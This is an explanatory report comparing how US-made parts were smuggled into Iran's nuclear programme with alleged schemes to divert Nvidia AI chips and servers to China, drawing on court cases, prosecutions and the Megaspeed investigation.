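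Even these sellers hesitated to deal with Cheng, who claimed that his customer was in Singapore. Wang worried that MKS could trace an instrument to him by its serial number, and that a payment from Cheng's company would be further evidence. Cheng therefore agreed to remove the serial numbers, pay a company owned by Wang's relative and ship from Hong Kong instead of Shanghai. He told Jamili that they had been lucky to meet "a person who loves money too much".

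The first four shipments, between April and August 2009, carried 185 transducers. About nine months later, another 1,000 began to follow in seven shipments, the last in early 2011. The Iranians had asked for batches of 50 to 150 to avoid alarming MKS or the US government. Cheng repacked the transducers in small plain boxes and sent them to Tehran by courier, addressing some to Eyvaz and others to Jamili's company. In their chats, Cheng and Jamili called the transducers "caterpillar parts" and later "electronic current indicators".

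Those 1,185 instruments may have met most of Iran's needs at the time. Albright and colleagues estimated that each cascade used about 20. They based this partly on a photograph of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad visiting Natanz and partly on Pakistani drawings. By early 2012 Iran had installed 58 cascades, which would have needed about 1,160 instruments. The estimate leaves out spares and breakages, and Albright had testified for the prosecution. But Jamili's messages also suggest the supply was large. In June 2011 he told Cheng that the customer had enough in its warehouse for six months and did not want another 1,000.

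The prosecutions came too late to stop any of these deliveries. Agents arrested Hu in May 2012 at a hotel in North Andover, near MKS's headquarters. He pleaded guilty, and in July 2014 a court in Boston sentenced him to 34 months in prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Denying Export Privileges* (2016) barred him from any dealings in US exports until July 2024.

British police arrested Cheng in February 2014, when he came to Britain to watch a football match, and Britain extradited him that December. A year later he pleaded guilty to six charges. According to *Extradited Chinese National Guilty of Supplying Iran with Goods*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, he admitted only to the 185 transducers from 2009. At the sentencing hearing, however, prosecutors presented evidence for all 1,185. On 27 January 2016 the judge sentenced him to nine years in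 prison. She found that he had "knowingly provided material support to develop a nuclear weapon", according to the same office's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*.

Eleven days before Cheng's sentencing, the United States dropped the charges against Jamili in a prisoner exchange with Iran, so he never went to court. Cheng's lawyer called Jamili the "main actor" and "instigator" of the trade, according to RFE/RL's *Jailed Man Complains U.S. Freed Iranian Co-Defendant In Swap Deal*.

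How investigators discovered the scheme is not public. Shipments from Massachusetts to Shanghai had risen unusually fast, but good sales could have explained that, and Stewart thought an intelligence tip was more likely to have exposed the scheme. The licensing system had approved the exports because it relied on customer names supplied by people who were lying.

Iran obtained another 108 transducers by a different route. Inficon, a Swiss manufacturer, sold them to a Taiwanese company in early 2009 with a certificate naming a Chinese end user. Inficon's chief executive told the Associated Press that he would have refused the sale if he had known they would go to Iran (Taipei Times, 2010).

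Of the nuclear cases, this one most resembles chip smuggling, because the product had legitimate buyers all over China and the fraud consisted of giving a false customer name. The main difference is that an order for 50 AI chips is unremarkable, whereas by 2009 European manufacturers and governments investigated any enquiry for more than 50 such transducers, which is why Iran needed help from inside MKS.

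### Undercover sellers and sabotaged parts

American agents also posed as suppliers. They offered controlled goods or answered buyers' enquiries, and let each buyer explain in writing what he wanted and how he planned to hide it. They then waited for him to travel to a country where he could be arrested.

Court records document several of these operations. In 2007 agents running a fake American supplier lured Amir Hossein Ardebili, who bought military electronics for Iran, to a meeting in Tbilisi. He pleaded guilty, and a US court sentenced him to five years in prison in 2009. In a case announced in 2012, prosecutors alleged that an Iranian, Parviz Khaki, had asked a contact in China for 20 tons of maraging steel for centrifuges, not knowing that the contact was an American agent.

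An undercover sale can expose a buyer without supplying him with anything, and it gives other buyers a reason to distrust new sellers. But it can lead to an arrest only if the buyer travels abroad. Ardebili and Cheng did, while Jamili stayed in Iran.

Supplying deliberately faulty goods is a different method, because the buyer has to receive and install them. The evidence for it is much weaker. James Lawler, the former CIA officer, spoke of faulty equipment sold through the agency's front companies but did not list the parts or the damage. In the best-documented operation against Iran, the CIA had a Russian engineer deliver flawed plans for a nuclear weapon component to Iran's mission in Vienna in 2000. Evidence at the 2015 trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer convicted of leaking the operation, confirmed the delivery. It is not known whether the plans misled anyone.

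The evidence that parts were sabotaged comes mainly from Iranian statements and press reports. In 2006 a power supply failed at Natanz and about 50 centrifuges broke. Gholamreza Aghazadeh, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that someone had "manipulated" the equipment. The New York Times reported in 2008 that the power supplies had come through the Tinners, who worked for the CIA, and that inspectors had found altered vacuum pumps in both Iran and Libya. In 2012 an Iranian member of parliament accused the German company Siemens of selling Iran equipment with explosives inside. Siemens denied supplying the nuclear programme at all.

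Fear of bad parts may have caused Iran trouble even when the parts were good. A buyer who depends on smugglers cannot ask the manufacturer to confirm that an instrument is genuine. In 2011, Iran's purchasing office questioned whether Cheng's transducers came from the United States because they had no serial numbers, and he had to send photographs of the original boxes.

### The UN procurement channel

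The 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions, also created a legal way for it to buy nuclear goods. When a company wanted to sell Iran a listed item, its government sent the Security Council a proposal with a statement of the end use signed by Iran. A working group of the countries in the deal reviewed the proposal, and the sale could go ahead if the group agreed and the Council did not object. International inspectors could check how Iran used goods designed for nuclear work, and the exporting country could check how it used dual-use goods.

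The channel also made Iran responsible for what it bought. Under ordinary export controls, the seller or middleman breaks the law, and the government behind the order can deny knowing about it. Once the channel opened in January 2016, Iran itself would breach the deal if it imported a listed good without permission. Stewart considered this an improvement but pointed out that most evidence of smuggling comes from intelligence, which governments are reluctant to share. The UN's panel of experts on Iran might have investigated independently, but it had just closed, and nobody had reported the MKS case to it even while it existed.

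Governments submitted only a few dozen proposals over the lifetime of the procurement channel. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits on enrichment. By mid-2025 the working group had met 99 times but had no proposals to review, according to the United Nations (2025).

On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and Britain invoked the deal's "snapback" clause, which let a party bring back the earlier UN sanctions without a vote that Russia or China could veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition*. Their return ended the procurement channel and restored the older bans on supplying Iran's enrichment programme. Russia and China reject the snapback and say that the whole arrangement expired on 18 October 2025, ending both the channel and the bans.

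The dispute has stopped the UN from supervising the sanctions. The snapback was supposed to revive a Security Council committee and its panel of experts. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the committee still had no chair in June, and Russia and China had blocked the candidates for the panel and an update of the sanctions list in April. The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026 has made agreement harder.

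The IAEA's board voted on 9 September to refer Iran to the Security Council, according to *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026). Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to extend the mandate of the Council's Iran sanctions panel for a year, although 11 of the 15 members had voted for it. *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the mandate was due to end on 26 September and that no expert had started work.

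Countries that accept the snapback can still enforce the sanctions through their own laws. The French ambassador said France would study how to ensure they are enforced. One possibility, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), is a monitoring team that includes France, Germany, Britain and the United States, like the one set up after the UN's panel on North Korea closed. Such a team could publish what its members know, but it would have no authority over companies in China, where Cheng found most of his goods.

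### How much delay?

The main evidence that interdiction slowed Iran down is the time it took to turn designs into machines. Iran had drawings of Pakistan's older centrifuge in 1987 but did not begin enriching on an industrial scale until 2007. Pakistan, which bought its parts when controls were looser, had its plant fully running about eight years after Khan came home. The faster model took Iran even longer. Iran had the drawings by 1996, but before the 2015 deal it had installed only about 1,000 of the centrifuges it developed from them, which needed carbon fibre.

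The war with Iraq, which lasted until 1988, also held Iran back, as did its suspension of enrichment for much of 2003 to 2005 during talks with European governments. Some scholars attribute most of the delay to Iran itself. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that weapons programmes in states with weak institutions tend to fail because political leaders interfere with the scientists and managers. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that a small team can build a basic centrifuge with ordinary workshop tools, so export controls cannot be the main obstacle.

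Iran's early breakdowns give this view some support. Aghazadeh said that centrifuges had shattered because technicians assembled them with bare hands and left traces that unbalanced the rotors. Interdiction did not cause those failures. But poor workmanship and poor supply are hard to separate, because a programme that cannot buy a good component has to make its own or accept a worse one, and the resulting failure looks like bad engineering.

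The effect of sabotage is no easier to measure. Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, attacked the equipment that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz. Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, probably because of Stuxnet, but replaced them within months.

In the MKS case, Iran agreed to pay around $1,800 for a transducer that ordinary customers bought for $1,000 to $1,200. Over the whole supply, the difference was probably $1 million or less, before the Iranian middlemen took their share. Delivery took about two years. Hu's arrest closed this source but did not visibly delay construction. Between February 2012 and February 2013, Iran went from 58 installed cascades of its basic centrifuge to 89, or roughly 15,000 machines. Iran may have had instruments in stock or found another supplier, and not all of the new cascades were running.

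Controls probably slowed Iran's work on advanced centrifuges more than on basic ones, because the advanced machines depended on materials that Iran could neither make nor store for long, but this effect faded over time. By June 2025 Iran was operating several thousand carbon-fibre centrifuges and, according to the IAEA, had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Israeli and American air strikes that month put its main enrichment plants out of action. Inspectors have not been able to verify the uranium since.

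## How AI chips are smuggled to China

Employees of MKS's Shanghai office diverted roughly $6.5 million worth of pressure transducers over about five years. US prosecutors allege that another group sent $510 million worth of AI servers to China in about three weeks in the spring of 2025. Both groups depended on giving a false name for the customer.

The public knows about the chip cases mainly from prosecutors. An indictment or criminal complaint sets out what prosecutors believe they can prove, and the courts presume the defendants innocent. A guilty plea is stronger evidence, but it covers only that defendant's own offences. A Texas businessman, his company and a Taiwanese broker have pleaded guilty. Much of the rest was still unproven in December 2026.

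### Buyers inside the United States

Prosecutors say Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their company, Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida, as a front to buy Nvidia chips for China. The company never took part in a property deal, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Brian Raymond, who owned an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied the chips. Fortune (2025) reported that the indictment describes his company as a licensed distributor of Nvidia's GPUs, so the chips came from an ordinary commercial source. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, was in the United States on a student visa.

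The group allegedly attempted four exports. Two succeeded between October 2024 and January 2025 and took 400 A100 chips to China. The A100 is a generation older than the H100, and 400 of them come to about 125 H100-equivalents. Investigators stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise computers containing H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), a survey published on 1 December, still described Janford's role as alleged.

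Alan Hao Hsu, a buyer in the Houston area, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

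The Wire China found the source of the chips in Hsu's plea agreement. He had initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 of them from the computer maker Lenovo for around $160 million, or about $23,000 each. Lenovo called it a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, his paperwork and his assurances about export rules. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Because the sale was domestic, it needed no licence, so BIS had no application to examine.

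The $160 million includes attempted smuggling, so it overstates the value of the chips that reached China. Authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper.

The best-known detail of that investigation, the relabelling of the chips, is an allegation in a separate complaint against Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Hsu is not known to have admitted any relabelling. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates bought GPUs through intermediaries who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence, and that Gong's workers then relabelled the chips "SANDKYAN".

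A third man, Benlin Yuan, ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. He allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled goods for a logistics company in Hong Kong and agreed to have them avoid mentioning China. Prosecutors say that after the authorities detained some of the equipment, he led discussions about a story that might get it released. Agents arrested him and Gong in late 2025.

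The Justice Department announced the two arrests on the day President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. Nvidia responded that even older products faced strict review on the secondary market, and that millions of controlled GPUs were in use in businesses, homes and schools, according to Axios' *DOJ: 2 men detained over scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China*. Hsu's sentencing was set for 18 February 2026, with a maximum of ten years in prison.

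The newest of the large American cases concerns Earthmade Computer, a reseller in City of Industry, California. A grand jury indicted its owner, Greg Lui, on 29 September 2026. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that prosecutors accuse Lui of using the company to buy more than $300 million of restricted servers in 2023 and 2024. He and others allegedly sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with papers that named permitted end users and destinations.

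One alleged order was for 27 servers, sold for about $7.6 million and shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. One of Lui's alleged accomplices later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade also received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia that had no obvious use for servers. Lui faces charges of conspiracy to break the export rules, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. The case was still in its early stages in December.

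### Help from inside the industry

Super Micro Computer, a California company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, with conspiring to send the company's servers to China. They also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they called a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* does not name Super Micro, but the company has acknowledged the case and cut ties with all three.

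The plan allegedly started with customers in China, whose brokers worked with Liaw and Chang. The two men had executives at a Southeast Asian company order the servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then moved them into unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Super Micro had to approve such large allocations internally, so the defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly produced false records showing the Southeast Asian company as the end user.

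That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In its announcement, the department alleged that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It gave no figure for other periods, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount diverted. The $510 million is about five times what the CIA thought Libya paid Khan for an entire centrifuge plant, not adjusted for inflation.

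Liaw and Chang allegedly had to deceive their employer's compliance staff, as the MKS employees in Shanghai had done with a second set of books. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of servers that had already left for China. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes.

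The group allegedly reused some of the dummies that December, when a US Commerce Department officer came to inspect the purchases. Security cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing the dummies, using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers so they could be moved to other machines. Prosecutors say Sun answered the officer's questions during the inspection while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

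Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts: conspiracies to break the export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. His agreement with prosecutors requires him to provide information and testimony if they ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court will sentence him in September 2027.

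Sun's plea makes the basic account of the scheme much harder to dispute, but it does not establish that Liaw directed the scheme. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors say he is living in Taiwan.

Super Micro is not a defendant and describes itself as a victim. In August 2026 its board reported that an investigation had found no evidence that any current senior manager had known of the scheme. That finding did not cover people who had already left, including Liaw. Gerut (2026), in *Ex-Super Micro exec married to Nvidia’s former sales chief*, described a lawsuit in which shareholders claim that a former executive controlled the company's supply of Nvidia chips and must have known where the servers were going. She and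 Super Micro deny that she decided which customers received them, and prosecutors have not charged her.

Nvidia employees are among the accused in a separate case in Taiwan, according to *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China* (Dent, 2026). On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers containing the B300, a Blackwell-generation chip. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 600 chips, far fewer than in the Super Micro case but much more advanced than Janford's A100s. The Taiwanese courts have not yet decided whether the defendants are guilty.

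### Fraud charges in Singapore

The American chip rules are not part of Singapore's law, so Singapore instead prosecutes people who lie to their suppliers. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) repeats the government's position that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

In February 2025 the police and customs service began investigating several companies, including the cloud computing firm Megaspeed, after an anonymous tip about servers that might contain Nvidia chips. The servers had gone to Malaysia, possibly on the way to somewhere else. Ministers have stressed that no foreign government asked for the investigation.

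The main defendants ran the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies. Prosecutors accuse its chief executive, Alan Wei Zhaolun, its finance chief, Jenny Lim, and its head of sales, Aaron Woon Guo Jie, of conspiring to deceive Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. Chua (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case* that they allegedly told the three suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying.

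Li Ming, a Chinese national, faces a related charge. He allegedly told Super Micro twice in November 2023 that he worked for a company, Luxuriate Your Life, that would keep the servers and lease them to others. A company with no AI business of its own can explain why it needs so many servers by claiming that it will lease them out. The claim also gives the supplier a reason not to expect the buyer's name on the finished data centre.

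In November 2026 the police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reported that Shi was a director of Superphi and the chief operating officer of NJ Global. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reported that the transactions took place between May 2024 and February 2025. If the police are right, Aperia told its suppliers that it would use the servers itself and then passed hundreds of them to other companies.

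The charges against Shi show that a fraud law can apply far along a supply chain. If Aperia obtained the servers by fraud, they are the proceeds of a crime, and anyone who took them with good reason to suspect this may be guilty of money laundering. Shi faces 41 charges, each with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The police have also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million) and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

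A fraud case also provides limited evidence about smuggling. Prosecutors must show that the defendants lied about the end user, but not who the real end user was, so the Singapore courts could convict everyone involved without establishing that any server reached China. In July 2026 the first four defendants had not yet entered pleas, according to ChinaTechNews' *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). By November the charges covered five people and six companies. Singapore and the United States have agreed to keep in touch about their investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

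### The roles in a chip network

Each smuggling scheme has the same basic roles: a customer in China who pays for the chips, a buyer with a plausible address, a false end user (often the buyer itself) and a transit company.

One company can fill several of these roles. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case was both the buyer and the false end user, and it rented the warehouse where inspectors saw the dummies. Other groups divided the work. In another American case, the Department of Justice alleges that three people used the names of Thai companies as the supposed purchasers. One of them ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained a controlled chip, from a California manufacturer for about $170 million in October 2023.

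Until the new licence rule of November 2026, the choice of transit country made the paperwork easier. EconoTimes described a Los Angeles case in which the export papers for shipments marked for Malaysia or Singapore appeared valid, and the exporter lied mainly about what would happen to the goods after they left.

Khan's network and Iran's suppliers included the same four roles, along with several that the chip trade does not need.

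| Role | Nuclear networks | AI chip networks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | A government programme, such as Libya's, buying for one kind of plant | Chinese companies, mostly unnamed in the charges |
| Buyer | Tahir's companies in Dubai; Sihai Cheng in Shanghai | Janford, Hao Global, Earthmade, Aperia |
| False end user | A Gulf trading company; Racy System, a supposed maker of medical cleaning equipment | Aperia; the unnamed company in the Super Micro case; companies in Thailand |
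| Transit company | Firms in Dubai's free zone that repacked parts for Libya | Logistics firms in Southeast Asia and Hong Kong |
| Makers of parts | Workshops in Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa | None, because the servers arrive complete |
| Technical specialists | The Tinners, Lerch and Khan's own staff | None needed beyond ordinary data-centre engineers |
| Secret designs | Khan's drawings and manufacturing manuals | None |

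The customers of the two trades differ more than the table shows. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme, it cancelled its order and its officials talked to investigators. A Chinese company that has received smuggled servers has no similar reason to talk, and other companies would still want the chips if it stopped buying. Investigators therefore learn about the chip trade mostly from the sellers' side, through shipping papers, bank transfers and the messages of people they arrest.

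Buyers and transit companies do much the same work in both trades, and repacking goods takes no knowledge of uranium or chips. But the middlemen in Dubai and Shanghai needed an introduction to the people who had the goods. Cheng could get transducers only through Wang and the MKS employees, whereas Hsu could order from Lenovo.

### How easily members can be replaced

Khan depended on a small circle of people, and one workshop's failure to make rotors could delay the whole Libyan order. None of the chip cases includes a comparable failure. The defendants include resellers, salesmen and a student, and the most difficult technical task described in the announcements is attaching labels.

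The dates of the cases support the same conclusion. If the charges are accurate, the Janford, Hao Global, Super Micro, Earthmade and Aperia groups were all active in autumn 2024. The announcements do not link them, though Aperia and the company in the Super Micro case shared a supplier. Khan's network collapsed when it lost the few people who ran it, but arresting Hsu in Texas would not have affected the alleged operation in Singapore.

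An informer can also reveal less about such a trade. The Tinners could tell the CIA about Khan's suppliers in several countries, because the network needed all of them to build one plant. Sun may be an important witness against Liaw, but he is unlikely to know much about Lui's customers or Aperia's resales.

The profits give new recruits a clear reason to come forward. The price of Lui's alleged order works out at about $280,000 a server, or $35,000 a chip if each server held eight. The smuggled servers that CNAS described sold for $50,000 a chip. The two sales may have involved different models, so the difference is only a rough guide to the profit. Even a much smaller margin would give a good living to someone who could move a few dozen servers. In Singapore, prosecutors accuse Wei of spending more than S$38 million of the alleged profits on a house, according to *Man handed 41 charges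 in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026).

The evidence does not show that anyone has taken over from an arrested smuggler. Public cases reveal only the groups investigators caught, usually a year or more after the goods moved, so a period without new charges could mean that the trade has shrunk or that nobody has found the newer groups yet. The argument that smugglers are easy to replace rests on how little the work requires and how many groups managed it at the same time.

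Some members would still be hard to replace. A company that orders $2.5 billion worth of servers needs access to a great deal of money and a business that could plausibly use them, and a shell company founded last month cannot easily get either. The supplier must also be willing to allocate that many machines to one customer. In the Super Micro case, the alleged organisers included a board member and the head of a regional office, who could help an unlikely buyer through the company's internal approvals. Qiang Hu had done the same for Racy System at MKS.

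Insiders were probably essential to an operation of that size, but other groups operated without them. Prosecutors have not accused anyone at a manufacturer of helping Hao Global or Earthmade, and those two cases together involve completed or attempted shipments of about $460 million in chips and servers. Catching corrupt employees may therefore prevent the largest single orders but still allow many smaller ones.

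## Megaspeed and the question of what counts as diversion

In the chip cases that have reached court, prosecutors mostly describe servers that went to China and people who lied about the servers' destination. The Megaspeed case is less straightforward because sales to the company may have broken US rules even if the chips never reached China, and Chinese companies may have used the chips without anyone breaking the rules.

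Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, reportedly acquired about $4.8 billion of Nvidia equipment. By 5 December 2026 nobody had proved that Megaspeed diverted any of it.

### Three meanings of "diversion"

At the US Senate banking committee's hearing with Nvidia's chief executive on 3 December 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained in one sentence about chip smuggling, third-country intermediaries and "remote access workarounds" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). People call all three "diversion", but they became subject to licences at different times.

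Someone may physically ship the chips to China, which has needed a licence since the first chip rules of October 2022.

A supplier may instead sell the chips to a company abroad that is secretly Chinese. The headquarters rule has required a licence for such sales since 17 November 2023. It treats Hong Kong as part of China. Having a Chinese lender or customer does not by itself make a buyer Chinese under the rule.

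The chips may also stay abroad with a non-Chinese company that rents them to Chinese users. BIS reaffirmed in 2014 that such rentals were not exports, and it has required licences for large ones only since 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster warned that the new rule also contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals, so companies that relied on the old position may still have to defend it.

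| What happens to the chips | October 2022 to 16 November 2023 | 17 November 2023 to 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped to China | Licence needed for the fastest chips | Licence needed for slower versions too; case-by-case review for the H200 from January 2026 | Same |
| Sold to a Chinese-headquartered company elsewhere | No licence in most countries if the chips stay there | Licence needed | Licence needed |
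| Rented to Chinese companies from abroad | No licence | No licence | Licence needed above roughly 760 H100-equivalents; existing services have until 17 February 2027 |

Physical shipment is the only form of diversion with a close equivalent in the centrifuge trade. Khan's front companies in Dubai were a transit point for centrifuges bound for Libya, which needed the machines on its own soil. A Chinese company, however, can use an AI server in Malaysia almost as well as one in China.

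### The change of ownership in 2023

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese video game company. It took its present name in March 2023, when Huang Le Limited became its owner, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Huang Le is another name for Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's managing director that month. In November 2023, Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company, took over all the shares, and her directorship ended.

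McGuire, drawing on reporting by the New York Times, finds the timing of the transfer suspicious. He places it three weeks after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese-headquartered buyers. He must be counting from the October announcement, since the rules took effect on 17 November. Four days after the transfer, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

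The lack of cash is weak evidence, because a new data-centre company can borrow against a large customer's contract. The four days are harder to explain, because if Nvidia began its review after the transfer, it had almost no time to find out who was behind Swiftdata. If it began earlier, it was reviewing a company that Alice Huang's firm still owned, and should have asked why the owner had changed.

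Alibaba, a Chinese internet company that also develops AI models, soon committed to being a large customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars to buy chips. Liang reported that Bloomberg had counted at least $4.6 billion worth of imported Nvidia hardware up to November 2025 and had called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) gives a higher figure of $4.8 billion over two years. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts the number of GPUs at more than 136,000, or about $35,000 each.

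A much larger figure, $13.3 billion, comes from internal records that Reuters reviewed, but it measures something different. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), it covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions from 2024 and 2025. The records also include about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, appears repeatedly in the records. Its dealings with Megaspeed involved billions of dollars in refundable deposits, as well as agreements for Blackwell-based systems and for computing capacity through 2028.

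The company register does not reliably show who ran Megaspeed. It lists one director for both Megaspeed and Swiftdata, Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean whose whereabouts are unclear. Reporters who went to Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found an interior design firm. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described Alice Huang as chief executive, chairperson and a key controller of Megaspeed in June 2025, about 19 months after her directorship ended. The police later concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role.

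She is a Hong Kong resident and was not based in Singapore. If she ran the company from Hong Kong, that would be evidence that its real headquarters were there, though a court would also consider who owned Swiftdata and who made its decisions.

### The inspections and the halt to sales

The United States and Singapore investigated Megaspeed separately for months. The Commerce Department began in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). Singapore's police and customs began in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs said Singapore did not learn of the American interest until 24 June 2025, when BIS agents came to inspect Megaspeed.

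In May 2025, American investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, agents also carried out an inspection with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang. The US departments call the visit an enforcement action, while Singapore calls it a voluntary check. Neither government's statement includes a count of the servers.

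Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, told the Senate committee that the company's own visits to Megaspeed's data centres had led to the halt in sales. He said Megaspeed's people seemingly "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). By June Nvidia had also received the government's request for records, so it knew investigators were interested in this customer. His testimony does not rule out that the request helped to prompt the decision.

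McGuire writes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after the halt. One possible source was Aivres, a main supplier before the halt and the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, a US list of companies that need a licence to receive American goods and seldom get one. Aivres could still buy chips inside the United States without a licence, and could send them to Megaspeed without one as long as Megaspeed was really a Singapore company.

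Nvidia's list governed only its own sales. An Entity List entry for Megaspeed would have applied to every seller, but BIS did not add the company until November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

### How the case moved to the Justice Department

In August 2025, while BIS agents were investigating Megaspeed, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed them and wrote that Jeff Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to get in touch. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow the rules strictly, according to a Commerce official. Even so, some officials thought that Teter's emails had broken proper procedure and might weaken a later prosecution, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises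 the New York Times reporting on these events.

The two departments gave a shorter account in their joint statement of 16 November 2026. They said the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June inspection, and did not mention the emails or a pause. They also said they wanted to correct inaccurate reports, but did not name any. Both accounts can be true, because prosecutors normally lead a criminal case and may also have wanted to protect this one from a procedural challenge. Neither account shows whether the agents had to abandon any of their work.

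Members of the administration disagreed openly about why BIS had not listed Megaspeed sooner. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. President Trump defended Lutnick and said he was being careful not to upset China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). If that was why BIS waited, the delay resembles Washington's restraint over Khan's purchases during the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

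The case became a public scandal in the autumn of 2026, when news reports said that US authorities suspected Alice Huang of helping China get round the chip controls and of working for Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang admitted having had a relationship with her, which matters for enforcement because he headed the company that had to judge whether Megaspeed was a safe customer. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump intervened. He denies giving her confidential information. China has dismissed the spying claims as smears, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

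### Three countries' inquiries

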